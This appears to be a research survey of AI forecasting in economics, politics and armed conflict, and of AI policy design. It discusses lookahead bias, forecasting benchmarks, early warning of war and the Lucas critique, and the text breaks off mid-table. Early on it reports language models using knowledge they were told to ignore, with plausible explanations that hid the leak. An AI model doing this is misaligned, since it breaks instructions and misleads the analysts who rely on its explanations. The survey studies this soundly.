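In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) tested whether a model obeys an instruction to ignore events after a given date. They sent it two requests with the same statistics, for instance a US interest rate of 3%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%. One request gave the true date of those figures, 15 May 2005, and the other gave a false date, 15 February 2030. In both, they told the model to use nothing it knew about the world after 15 May 2002 except the figures provided. A model that obeys should make the same forecast for both requests, so if the forecasts differ, the true date has probably led the model to use knowledge it was told to ignore.

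The two Bank of Russia economists ran this test on 80 quarterly dates between 2005 and 2025. For each request, they drew 100 forecasts from each of three models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three models failed the test for interest rates, inflation and growth, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

The gaps were especially large around the financial crisis and the pandemic. The models mostly described a recession and forecast low numbers when given the November 2008 figures with their true date, but treated inflation as the greater danger when the same figures were dated 2030. DeepSeek's explanations often sounded logical and did not always mention real events of the period, so an economist who read only the explanations could easily have missed the problem.

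Failing the test does not prove that a model used the outcome, because people forecasting in November 2008 also knew that the financial system was in trouble. Eliseev and Seleznev found few answers that openly mentioned anything after the forecast date. One came from a second version of the test, which lets the model use everything up to the forecast date. When asked about inflation as of 15 August 2008, Qwen3 cited the sharp fall in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009".

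More often, the models drew on background knowledge of the period, such as policy debates and the state of the banks. They have plenty of this knowledge about past years but very little about the months after their training ends. Eliseev and Seleznev call the resulting distortion context bias. It can make a hindsight test exaggerate future accuracy even if knowledge of the outcomes doesn't leak into the forecasts, and it may explain much of the decline in GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy after its training cutoff.

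*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* measures recall more directly. The researchers gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and its "lookahead propensity" is the total probability it assigns to "up" and "down". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares jumped by about 318% after news of a government loan, the model assigned a probability of about 99.99% to "up". The average propensity was well above zero for the years covered by the training text and fell almost to zero in the year after that text ended.

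A high propensity shows only that the model commits to an answer. To see whether memory affects actual forecasts, the researchers estimated an equation of this form:

outcome = a + b × forecast + c × propensity + d × (forecast × propensity)

If forecasts predict better where the model recalls more, that points to contamination. A one-standard-deviation rise in the model's propensity to recall strengthened the predictive effect of its forecasts by about 32% for share prices, which it forecast from news headlines, and by 12% for company investment. Both effects disappeared after the training cutoff.

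The method needs far more observations than quarterly GDP figures provide, so it suits share prices better than economic growth.

### Models that stop at a date

*DatedGPT* presents a series of date-limited models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, each trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers sorted the web pages used for training by the date a crawler collected them. This keeps out later information, because a page collected in 2015 can't describe the events of 2016.

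Teaching the models to answer questions was harder. Developers usually do this with examples written by people or recent language models, which can include knowledge from later years. DatedGPT used a modern model to write questions and answers from each year's documents, then a program to reject any that contained words not found in the source document, except connecting words such as pronouns and conjunctions.

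In a test on stock news, a one-standard-deviation change in the date-limited models' signal predicted a difference of 0.283 percentage points in the next day's return. The figure rose to 0.330 when the team used the 2024 model for all the earlier years, because its training data could have included the outcomes. If the 2024 model was not otherwise better, about a seventh of its apparent skill came from this later data.

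The drawback of such models is that they are small. Each DatedGPT model has 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Eliseev and Seleznev note that date-limited models are several orders of magnitude smaller than leading ones. They are good for measuring lookahead bias, but their accuracy is weak evidence of how well a much more capable model would forecast.

### Newer models with web search

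Live tests avoid both the leak and the small model. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* used four agents with web search to produce hourly nowcasts of 16 US indicators released between December 2025 and May 2026. It compared these nowcasts with the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of professional economists in the week before each release.

The researchers' main score compares the stock market reaction implied by each agent's nowcast with the actual reaction, since share prices move when a statistic differs from the consensus. A perfect forecaster scores 1 and the consensus scores 0. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.004, effectively tied with the consensus, and the other three agents scored somewhat below zero. An agent that always repeated the consensus would also tie, but the researchers ran three tests for copying and found no sign of it.

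This is far better than GPT-4 Turbo's performance, and the agents update their estimates in response to news. On 8 April 2026, GPT-5's nowcast of March inflation rose within hours from about 2.7% to about 3%, after a report of low petrol stocks and the release of Federal Reserve minutes containing warnings of inflation. The official figure was 3.3%.

The agents were still weakest on inflation, the forecast that matters most to a central bank with an inflation target. They beat the consensus on production and housing, but two price indices and retail sales accounted for 87% of the average agent's shortfall. The researchers also simulated bets at prediction-market prices. Three of the four agents earned more on GDP than the Atlanta Fed's nowcast would have, but less than the New York Fed's. The Cleveland Fed's nowcast beat every agent on consumer prices, as it had beaten GPT-4 Turbo.

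A follow-up in July and August 2026 suggests one reason for the weakness. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, working alone, departed too far from the consensus and chose the right direction only 38% of the time. A team of agents that checked one another's work chose the right direction 54% of the time. It departed from the consensus much less and scored slightly better than it, at 0.020.

Small departures from the consensus are safer than large ones. If the true figure differs from the consensus by s, and a forecaster departs from the consensus by d, in the right direction with probability p, the expected squared error is s² + d² − 2sd(2p − 1). This is below the consensus's s² only if d is less than 2s(2p − 1), which is about a sixth of s when p is 54%. The team's average departure was about two-fifths of the average surprise, so the team was either right on the releases that mattered most or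 lucky, and two months of data are too few to tell which.

Colombia's central bank is running a longer experiment. In *Experimenting with Large Language Models for Inflation Forecasting in Colombia*, Garavito-Acosta, Martinez-Rivera and colleagues (2026) describe six versions of a request that asks OpenAI and Google models each day to forecast inflation over the next 24 months. They have no accuracy results yet, but they can show that the request affects the forecast. The simpler versions, which gave the models past data and little else, produced forecasts in which inflation returned fairly quickly to the bank's 3% target. The most elaborate version added economic rules and a web search for current shocks. Given that version in June 2026, when inflation was 6.1%, Google's Gemini forecast a rise to about 7.1% by the end of the year and a fall to 4.6% by December 2027.

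The second path may well be more realistic, and it resembles what Colombian analysts expected. But the elaborate request also told the models that a path which did not visibly reflect the shocks was inconsistent unless they could show what offset them, so the request partly dictated the answer. The OpenAI model also forecast about 7.1% for December 2026, but this is weak confirmation because both models worked from the same search summaries, which Gemini had prepared.

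Garavito-Acosta and colleagues also review similar work in Argentina, where a small OpenAI model roughly matched the central bank's survey of forecasters when inflation was moderate but badly underestimated the extreme spikes. The model was tested on past inflation, so its live forecasts could be worse.

### Language models as readers

Language models can also produce data for other forecasting models. In an ECB study, de Bondt and Sun (2025) had ChatGPT score economic activity from the comments and anecdotes in the news releases that accompany the purchasing managers' index, a monthly survey of firms. They added the score to two standard GDP nowcasts as an indicator. According to Reuters' Balazs Koranyi, this made the nowcasts significantly more accurate, although each release has only about two pages of text.

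Scoring text is a more cautious use of a language model than asking it for a forecast. An ordinary equation sets the score's weight, which should be near zero if the score is useless. Economists can also read the two pages and check whether the score makes sense. Lookahead bias remains, since the model may give a release from early 2020 a gloomier score because its training text described the recession that followed.

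Arunkumar and colleagues got less encouraging results with Federal Reserve statements and minutes. They asked models whether each document suggested, for example, tighter or looser policy, and used the answer only if three wordings of the question gave the same direction. Adding these answers did not reliably improve the team's own nowcasts of growth and inflation, or established ones such as the New York Fed's. The team's GDP nowcast was a poor test because it did not beat a running average of past growth. The kind of text may also matter, since firms' comments can contain news that no statistic has captured yet, while officials mostly discuss data that forecasters already have.

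The Czech National Bank (CNB) used a language model to sort groceries into the categories of the official price index. Central banks collect huge numbers of online prices but struggle to match products to these categories, partly because shops file baby food under "For children". The model converted product names and category names into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in which similar meanings lie close together, and the bank assigned each product to the nearest category. On products from the Czech Tesco website, the results agreed with the shop's own listing 99.7% of the time for broad categories and 80.1% for the narrowest. Some of the disagreements may be errors in the shop's listing, the problem that led the bank to try the method. The bank did not test whether better sorting makes inflation nowcasts more accurate.

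## Forecasting political events and armed conflict

AI agents are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Forecasting the outbreak of a war is much harder, because wars begin so rarely that even a good model will raise mostly false alarms.

### From a question to a probability

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built an early system that searched for news, made several forecasts and combined them. Most of today's agents still work roughly like this. Suppose someone asks whether a ceasefire signed last week will still hold in three months:

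1. The agent receives the question with some background, today's date and a rule for settling the answer. "Hold" needs a definition, such as fewer than 25 deaths in fighting.
2. It searches for information. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes how the system of one company, Cassi AI, does this. It generates sub-questions and search queries, then filters the results for relevance and recency.
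3. It looks for a base rate, which is how often the event happened in comparable cases. If 15 of 20 similar ceasefires lasted three months, the base rate is 75%.
4. It adjusts the base rate to the case. Metaculus, which runs forecasting tournaments, tells its own bots to write down the time left, what happens if nothing changes, and a scenario for each answer before they give a probability. The instructions also remind them that the world mostly changes slowly.
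5. The program repeats the forecast, often with models from different companies, and combines the answers. If five runs give 60%, 70%, 72%, 75% and 90%, the median is 72%.
6. Many programs then correct for a habitual bias. If past forecasts were too timid, the program might raise the odds to the power of 1.5. A probability of 72% means odds of 2.57 to 1, which become 4.12 to 1, or about 80%.

The last step is a simple form of Platt scaling, which estimates the correction from questions that have already resolved. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's review of its own analyses and other research, this step improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. The choice of model mattered most in the early tournaments. By autumn 2025 nearly everyone used a leading model, and a good program around it helped about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves.

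Combining forecasts helps only if their errors differ. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, teams of two to ten top bots did better than the best bot alone, but adding dozens of weaker bots made the combined forecast worse.

The agents' main advantage is the amount of material they can read. The newsletter Telling the Future, whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes an agent that read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board's PDFs. The author says an agent can do a week of his research in half an hour. He also finds that agents sometimes are overconfident, misapply probability or fail to read web pages that people can read easily.

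### The tournament record

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores probabilities given for events before anyone knows the outcomes. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from databases that track, for example, share prices and conflict events, and half from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. The main score, the Brier Index, is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), adjusted for how hard the questions were. Answering 50% every time scores 50 before that adjustment, and perfect forecasts score 100.

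In July 2026 the institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system, the best of them, was 0.41, so if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems the p-value was about 0.15. These results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before.

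The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of a few dozen questions, shows the same trend. In the spring of 2026, humans took the first two places and Preseen's AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the next Cup, decided on 5 September, AI systems came first, second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, working alone, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, according to an Economist article in the Hindustan Times.

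Metaculus's spring tournament was a more controlled comparison. Ten professional forecasters and the top ten bots answered the same 99 questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined each side's answers into a team forecast. The bot team lost by 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4.87-point loss to a 2.37-point win. Bots had lost the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, by 20.03 points. Individually, however, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot.

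### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the claim of parity. Its main objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters answered once, worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. They usually discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives, and Good Judgment cites trials in which teams consistently beat individuals.

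Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* also argues that database questions favour machines because they reward fast access to long data series, and that some market questions do too. In April, humans led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, but Cassi's system has since overtaken them.

The institute had conceded part of this before *Not So Fast* appeared. In its July announcement, it warned that the comparison with 2024 relied on a statistical extrapolation that "grows less reliable over time", and said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. It also defended the market questions as a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about novel events.

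Good Judgment's objection about teams is stronger than its objection about age. Metaculus's comparison was recent and combined the professionals' answers, and the AI systems came close there too. But it averaged ten people's separate forecasts rather than letting them argue, so AI systems have not yet been tested against superforecasters working in teams, when they are at their best.

### Copying the market

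ForecastBench shows entrants the market price for each market question, and that price is already a good forecast. A price of 36 cents on the dollar implies a probability of about 36%. The institute found that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices the model had seen. On 26 of 122 questions, the model submitted the market price as its forecast.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how a forecaster who simply copied market prices would score on ForecastBench. ForecastBench adjusts for the difficulty of a market question by subtracting the market's squared error on the day forecasts are due from the forecaster's squared error. Someone who always submitted the price shown, which is from ten days before the due date, would have scored 70.93 in August. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters scored 75.6.

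Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had seen. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the price when tested individually, which is fair because others had singled them out before the analysis. Their Brier scores were better by 0.022 and 0.017, respectively. These differences are small, but half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, which left little room for improvement.

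Much of an AI system's apparent skill on these questions may therefore come from the market price. The institute's baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%. These models could not search for news, so a full agent would probably score higher than they did without the price. Still, a defence ministry asking a confidential question about a neighbour's intentions will often have no market to consult, and a high score on market questions is weak evidence of how well an agent would answer such a question.

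The human forecasters also saw the market prices, so copying those prices doesn't explain why Cassi's system matched the humans. Copying matters more for anyone who hopes to learn something the market has missed. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system did no better than the market and relied heavily on market prices in its reasoning. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but their higher forecast improved the Brier score on that one decision by less than 0.01. A forecast of 100% is better than the market's only if the true chance is above about 96%.

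### Early warning of war

Governments and aid agencies also use models built to forecast conflict. Most start from event data, in which each row records one incident with its date, place, participants and type of violence. ACLED, a non-profit, pays some 150 researchers to record riots, attacks and battles around the world. Modellers count the incidents in each region and month, add indicators such as infant mortality or peace talks, and train a model on this data to predict future counts.

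ACLED's model, CAST, forecasts organised political violence up to six months ahead. The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* reports that CAST correctly forecast two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in the Brazilian state of Ceará in July 2023. ViEWS, a system led from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, also accounts for incentives to fight, such as oil or diamonds that successful rebels could seize. UN agencies use both systems.

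One exactly correct forecast for Ceará is weak evidence that CAST is accurate, since a model that makes forecasts for many regions every month will get some exactly right by luck. Criminal factions had also been fighting in the state before the forecast. ACLED's chief data scientist, Katayoun Kishi, says the best predictor of conflict is past conflict, so a fair test would compare CAST with a forecast that repeats recent months.

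Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, is more critical. He says his team finds only three public models useful, including CAST and ViEWS, and only once violence is under way. He considers all models unreliable for predicting the start of a new conflict. He thinks the data often miss what sets off a crisis, which may be, for example, a change in how people see inequality rather than in inequality itself.

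### Why most alarms are false

Rarity alone would make onsets hard to predict, even with much better data. Suppose a model covers 200 countries and wars begin in four of them each year. It catches 80% of the onsets and wrongly flags 5% of the other countries. On average, a year looks like this:

| | War begins | No war begins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 3.2 | 9.8 | 13 |
| No alert | 0.8 | 186.2 | 187 |
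| Total | 4 | 196 | 200 |

The model raises 13 alerts, of which about three are right. It classifies 95% of countries correctly, but a model that never raised an alert would classify 98% correctly, so this measure of accuracy is nearly meaningless for rare events. For half of its alerts to be right, the model could wrongly flag only 1.6% of peaceful countries.

If the same model instead predicted whether a country would have any serious violence, and 40 of the 200 countries did, it would raise 32 correct alerts and eight false ones. Four in five alerts would be right, even though the model had not improved. This may explain much of the difference Scognamillo sees between continuing conflicts and new ones.

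An alert that is wrong three times in four can still be useful. It raises the estimated chance of war from 2% to about 25%, which easily justifies sending a diplomat or stocking a warehouse with food, but does not justify mobilising an army.

Commercial claims often omit the false alarms. Verisk Maplecroft, a risk consultancy, released a war index to clients in May 2026. The firm says that in early January the index would have given a 66% probability of war in Iran, according to Fortune's *Wall Street is gaining access to new catastrophe models* (2026). The training data stopped in 2022, so it didn't include the war itself, but the firm announced the result after the war had begun. Israel and the United States had also bombed Iran in June 2025, so a high probability did not require much foresight. As with Rhombus's forecast about Ukraine, clients need to see the index's other forecasts to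 judge it.

Another Verisk model has predicted six of seven government collapses since October 2023, including the fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria. This is better evidence because the model was already running when they happened. But like the 80% in the example above, the figure is only the share of collapses that the model predicted, and a model that flagged half the world's governments could easily match it.

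The US Army tried to predict insurgent attacks in Afghanistan at a more local level with Raven Sentry, a system that looked for conditions associated with past attacks. Col. Thomas Spahr, an intelligence officer who later wrote an account of the project, put its accuracy at about 70%. That could be impressive or poor, depending on how common attacks were and whether the figure means the share of warnings that came true or the share of attacks the system predicted. The experiment ended with the American withdrawal in 2021, before it had run long enough to show how well the system worked.

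### RAND and the Iranian regime

RAND, an American think-tank that does much of its work for the US government, uses a method called Integrated Strategic Forecasting to break large questions into smaller ones. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* summarises the paper in which Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman developed the method. Analysts write several scenarios, identify what would drive each one, and turn the early signs of each into questions with clear answers. Forecasters assign probabilities to the possible answers, and the analysts revise the scenarios as the actual answers become known. On its website, RAND gives the example of a Russian invasion of the Baltic states, where one smaller question is how long Russia would need to rebuild its armoured forces after the fighting in Ukraine.

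RAND completed an AI system based on this approach in February 2026. When The Economist asked about Iran that spring, the system gave a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year, which is higher than many experts would have said. The system had no classified intelligence, and nobody at RAND vetted the inputs or the result, which they would do for a government client. According to Fortune, the system draws partly on the combined opinions of non-experts.

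Such a figure can be calculated from the answers to smaller questions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mass uprising has a 30% chance, and that the regime has a 50% chance of falling if there is one and 7% if there isn't. The total is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.07, or about 20%. If the chance of the regime falling after an uprising should have been 30% instead of 50%, the total drops to 14%. Breaking up the question is useful because it makes the assumptions visible, but each of them still has to be right.

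Whether or not the regime survives, that one outcome will be little evidence of how well calibrated the system is. RAND would need dozens of comparable forecasts to show that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

### What planners need to know

Planners want to know what will happen if they act, often years ahead, but tournaments mostly don't test this. Anthony Vassalo, who directs forecasting at RAND, told Fortune that RAND's results are meant to show policymakers how sanctions, diplomacy or support for civil society "would shift those probabilities in practice". This claim is much more ambitious than the one ForecastBench tests.

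There is little evidence on long-range forecasts because researchers have to wait for the outcomes. ForecastBench includes questions that run for up to ten years, but most of those resolved so far are short. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. People's forecasts become steadily less accurate the further ahead they look, though the decline is slower for skilled forecasters. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over AI when forecasting years ahead, but nobody has tested this rigorously.

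Fast change also makes long-range forecasting harder. Astral Codex Ten notes that leading human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. Starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly works well in most fields, but it fails when the past rate no longer applies, much as economic models failed after 2020.

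AI systems have had little testing on conditional forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute tested them around 2025 and found them significantly less accurate on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author spoke to people there. The systems seemed not to fully understand the questions. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters in 2026, and were preparing a new benchmark to measure the gap.

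Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a planner about cause and effect. Imagine 1,000 disputes, of which 200 are tense and 800 are calm. A navy sends an aircraft carrier to 80% of the tense ones and 10% of the calm ones, and its presence makes war less likely in both:

| | Chance of war with a carrier | Chance of war without |
|---|---|---|
| Tense dispute | 10% | 15% |
| Calm dispute | 1% | 2% |
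| All disputes | 7% | 2.7% |

War follows in 7% of the disputes where an aircraft carrier arrives and in 2.7% of the others, because the navy sends carriers where war is already likely. A forecaster can correctly report these figures as the chance of war with and without a carrier's arrival, but they don't measure the effect of sending one. A planner who assumes they do will keep the carrier at home and make war more likely.

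The remedy is to compare disputes that are alike in everything except the carrier. An AI system could do this by forecasting every combination of the relevant factors, which would be extremely laborious for people because even ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations. At least one company tries something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works, and the method fails if the forecaster leaves out a factor that matters.

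Forecasts of a decision's effects are difficult to test because nobody can rerun history with a different decision. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure its true effect, which they then compare with an AI system's forecast. Freeciv is far simpler than the real world, so forecasting well there would not show that a system can predict the effect of sanctions on Iran, though forecasting badly would be a strong reason not to use it for such questions.

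## From economic forecast to economic plan

To turn a forecast of next year's inflation into a plan, a central bank needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a prediction of what each action would cause. AI can't choose the goal. It can help with the predictions, but AI systems have a weak record so far on conditional forecasts like these.

### What a plan adds

Suppose a central bank wants 2% inflation and 5% unemployment, and its staff predict what will happen if the board holds or raises the interest rate. Economists often use a loss function to compare these outcomes. It squares each predicted gap from the target, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. The option with the smaller loss is better by this measure.

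| | Inflation | Unemployment | Loss, equal weights | Loss, unemployment counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 4% | 5% | 4 | 4 |
| Raise | 3% | 6.5% | 3.25 | 5.5 |

Two boards could accept every prediction in this table and still make opposite decisions because one cares more about jobs. Any program that uses such predictions to recommend an interest rate must give each goal a weight, so whoever sets the weights has already made part of the decision. The program is also limited to the actions it is given, so one that can only choose between interest rates will never suggest selling foreign reserves.

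### The Lucas critique

Predicting the effect of a new policy is harder than forecasting under existing policy, because people change their behavior in response. The American economist Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), and economists now call it the Lucas critique.

Imagine a country where inflation has varied around 2% for decades and everyone expects 2%. When prices rise faster than expected, firms hire more people, so that

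unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

An economist who looks only at past inflation and unemployment will find that the equation unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation fits the data well. This equation suggests that 6% inflation would cut unemployment to 3%. The government tries it, and at first it works. Then people come to expect 6% inflation, workers demand raises to match, and unemployment goes back to 5%, with inflation still higher than before.

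A random forest trained on the same history would learn the same pattern. It would pass out-of-sample tests until the government acted on the pattern, because those tests only check accuracy under the existing policy. More data from that policy wouldn't help. The critique matters most for untried policies, which are also where planners most need help. It matters less for small, familiar moves, such as a quarter-point rate rise, because they give people little reason to change their habits.

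Economists responded by building dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. These start from assumptions about what households and firms want, and calculate how they would respond to a new policy. The models can still fail if the assumptions about behaviour are wrong.

### The Czech board against its model

In 2022 the Czech National Bank's board overrode its DSGE model and held its interest rate at 7%, although the model implied raising it to 8%, 9%, 10% or even higher. Michl, who had just become governor, says the model didn't include the fact that companies had started to borrow in euros because Czech rates were so much higher. A further rise would therefore have affected them less. This is close to the Lucas critique, since the bank's own rate rises had weakened the link between its rate and what firms paid to borrow. The board also assumed that most of the inflation came from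 imported energy and goods, which Czech interest rates can't make cheaper. Two of the seven members at first voted for further rises.

Michl gives much of the credit for the fall in inflation to the strong koruna and the bank's public campaign for it, as well as to falling world prices. Official figures from two other Central European countries provide an independent check:

| | Highest policy rate | Peak inflation | Inflation in February 2024 |
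|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 7% | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Poland | 6.75% | 18.4% | 2.8% |
| Hungary | 18% | 25.7% | 3.7% |

Inflation fell steeply in all three countries, under very different interest rates. Michl himself cites a working paper in which staff at the Bank for International Settlements attribute 85% of the fluctuations in Czech inflation to global factors. That supports the decision not to raise rates to 10%, but it also means the board's strategy deserves less credit for the fall. Some of the fall was simply arithmetic. Czech annual inflation dropped from 6.9% in December 2023 to 2.3% in January 2024, mainly because the large price rises of January 2023 were no longer in the twelve-month comparison.

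Michl's account of the koruna is also incomplete. He says the market drove its rise in early 2023 and that the bank was not intervening. He doesn't mention that the bank sold roughly €25 billion of its reserves between May and the autumn of 2022 to stop the koruna from falling. A central bank with smaller reserves could not have done the same.

So the override was probably right, though perhaps not for all the reasons the governor gives. The case is weak evidence that boards should overrule their models in general, because a governor is less likely to give a lecture at MIT about an override that failed. The bank later had three independent teams review its methods. Their main conclusion was that it should use a variety of models and not rely on one.

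### Growth as a target

The figures a planner uses can change once they become targets. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when the authorities use it for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law in a broader form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

China's growth targets are a well-documented case. Local officials had better chances of promotion if their region grew fast, and they also supplied the growth figures. In January 2018 the government of Inner Mongolia admitted that about 40% of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 did not exist. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen, Hsieh and Song, 2019) re-estimated output from value-added tax records, which are harder to inflate, and put national growth between 2010 and 2016 about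 1.8 percentage points a year below the official figure. Other economists dispute that estimate.

A program told to maximise reported growth would make this worse. If it learned which loans were followed by the highest reported output, it would send credit to the regions that exaggerate most, and would do so more reliably as its forecasts of the reported figures improved. A planner could switch to tax receipts or electricity use, but these are trustworthy only as long as officials' promotions don't depend on them.

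### The AI Economist

The best-known attempt to have AI design economic policy deals with the Lucas critique by letting the simulated population learn. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a small game in which workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Some workers earn more per house than others. Each worker is a neural network that learns by trial and error to get more coins for less work. Another neural network sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the game shares the revenue equally among the workers.

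Training the workers and the tax authority at the same time is unstable, because every change in taxes changes what the workers should do, and vice versa. The researchers therefore introduced the cost of work gradually and had the workers practise under random taxes before the tax authority started to optimise. The tax authority then maximised either the workers' average well-being, with poorer workers counting more, or equality multiplied by productivity.

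The main comparison was with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives tax rates from the distribution of incomes and from how strongly people's incomes respond to taxes. In a simple economy that met the formula's assumptions, the AI tax authority found almost the same tax rates as the formula. In the house-building game it did better:

| Gain over the Saez formula | 4 workers | 10 workers |
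|---|---|---|
| Well-being, weighted towards the poor | over 8% | 2% |
| Equality × productivity | over 12% | 8.6% |

The researchers tried many values for the workers' response to taxes and gave the formula the one that produced its best results, about 3, where an ordinary statistical estimate would have given about 0.87. The formula still did worse because it assumes that one person's response doesn't affect anyone else. In the game, a higher tax on top incomes led the best builder to buy less wood and stone, which lowered prices and left the poorest workers with less.

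Zheng and colleagues state that their method avoids the Lucas critique because the workers adapt to each policy. This is true inside the game, where the workers even learned to dodge taxes by shifting income between years so more of it fell into low-tax brackets. But real taxpayers can also emigrate, work for cash or set up a company. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the result depends on people responding only in ways the researchers modelled.

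The gain was also smaller with ten workers than with four on both measures. Two group sizes are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect an 8% gain in a country of millions. A finance minister would also have trouble defending the tax schedule. In the four-worker game, it taxed incomes of 39 to 160 coins most heavily and the brackets on either side most lightly, and the researchers say they cannot give an intuitive explanation for the schedules. They say the results are not ready for real-world use. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), applied the approach to pandemic policy and also did not endorse using its policies.

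### Language models as policy designers

More recent projects use language models to simulate the population, the planner, or both. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one to simulate up to 100 workers, with incomes and occupations based on US census data, and the authority that taxes them. The abstract reports higher welfare than under the Saez formula, but the paper's list of contributions reports only similar welfare.

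The most useful finding is that the planner did better when it changed taxes less often. It reached 62% of the best achievable welfare when it changed them every 8 steps, and 90% when it waited 128 steps, because the workers had finished adjusting before it measured the result. A real government can also judge a tax too early if it relies on the first year's revenue.

Karten and colleagues also let the workers vote on whether to replace the planner, and argue that this mitigates the Lucas critique because the rules can evolve with the economy. That seems doubtful. The critique is about whether the simulated people would respond to a new policy as real people would, and voting doesn't make their responses more realistic. Some of those responses were also written in advance. In the sample description, an entrepreneur feels that higher taxes are a punishment for success, so it would not be surprising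 if he worked less when taxes rose.

In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) tried to make the simulated population more realistic by training it on US household surveys. They combined it with a conventional economic model and let a language model test tax policies in the simulation before choosing one. Simulated GDP in 2025 was 8.9% higher than when a language model chose without testing, and 10.3% higher under an epidemic shock.

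Those gains are so large that they probably have more to do with the simulation, or with how badly the untested choices did, than with tax policy. The researchers also measured them in the same simulated economy that the language model had used for practice, so the test was not independent. The simulation forecast output, consumption and capital for 2024 to within 0.8%, but had trouble with abrupt turning points. In the test data, 24% of people reported no working hours, but the model predicted only 7%. That is a serious gap in a tool for studying taxes on work. For what-if questions, Mi and colleagues could only check whether the simulated responses looked plausible.

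A better test would try the planner in an economy it hasn't practised in. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, propose this test for a small language model that learns to set policy in six standard macroeconomic models. They also point out that any planner that learns by trial and error can learn to do nothing, because an intervention's drawbacks are immediate while its benefits may arrive several quarters later. Using several models guards against the quirks of any one of them, but not against errors they share. The researchers warn that their simulators are not a reliable guide to the real economy.

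### Simulated central bankers

Other researchers simulate the people who make policy. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) simulates the Federal Open Market Committee, the twelve officials who set US interest rates. A language model plays each member, using a profile based on speeches, voting records, biographies, policy positions and communication styles, according to George Washington University's *Faux Fed, Real Stakes*. Each simulated member receives the economic data available at the time and forms a view. The members then discuss the economy in one round and the interest rate in another, the chair proposes a rate, and they vote. If a majority objects, the median of their preferred rates applies.

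Kazinnik and Sinclair ran this for 218 meetings between 2000 and June 2026. The table shows the average error in percentage points. The Taylor rule is a simple formula that sets the interest rate from inflation and the state of the economy.

| | All 218 meetings | 74 meetings where the rate changed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 0.083 | 0.128 |
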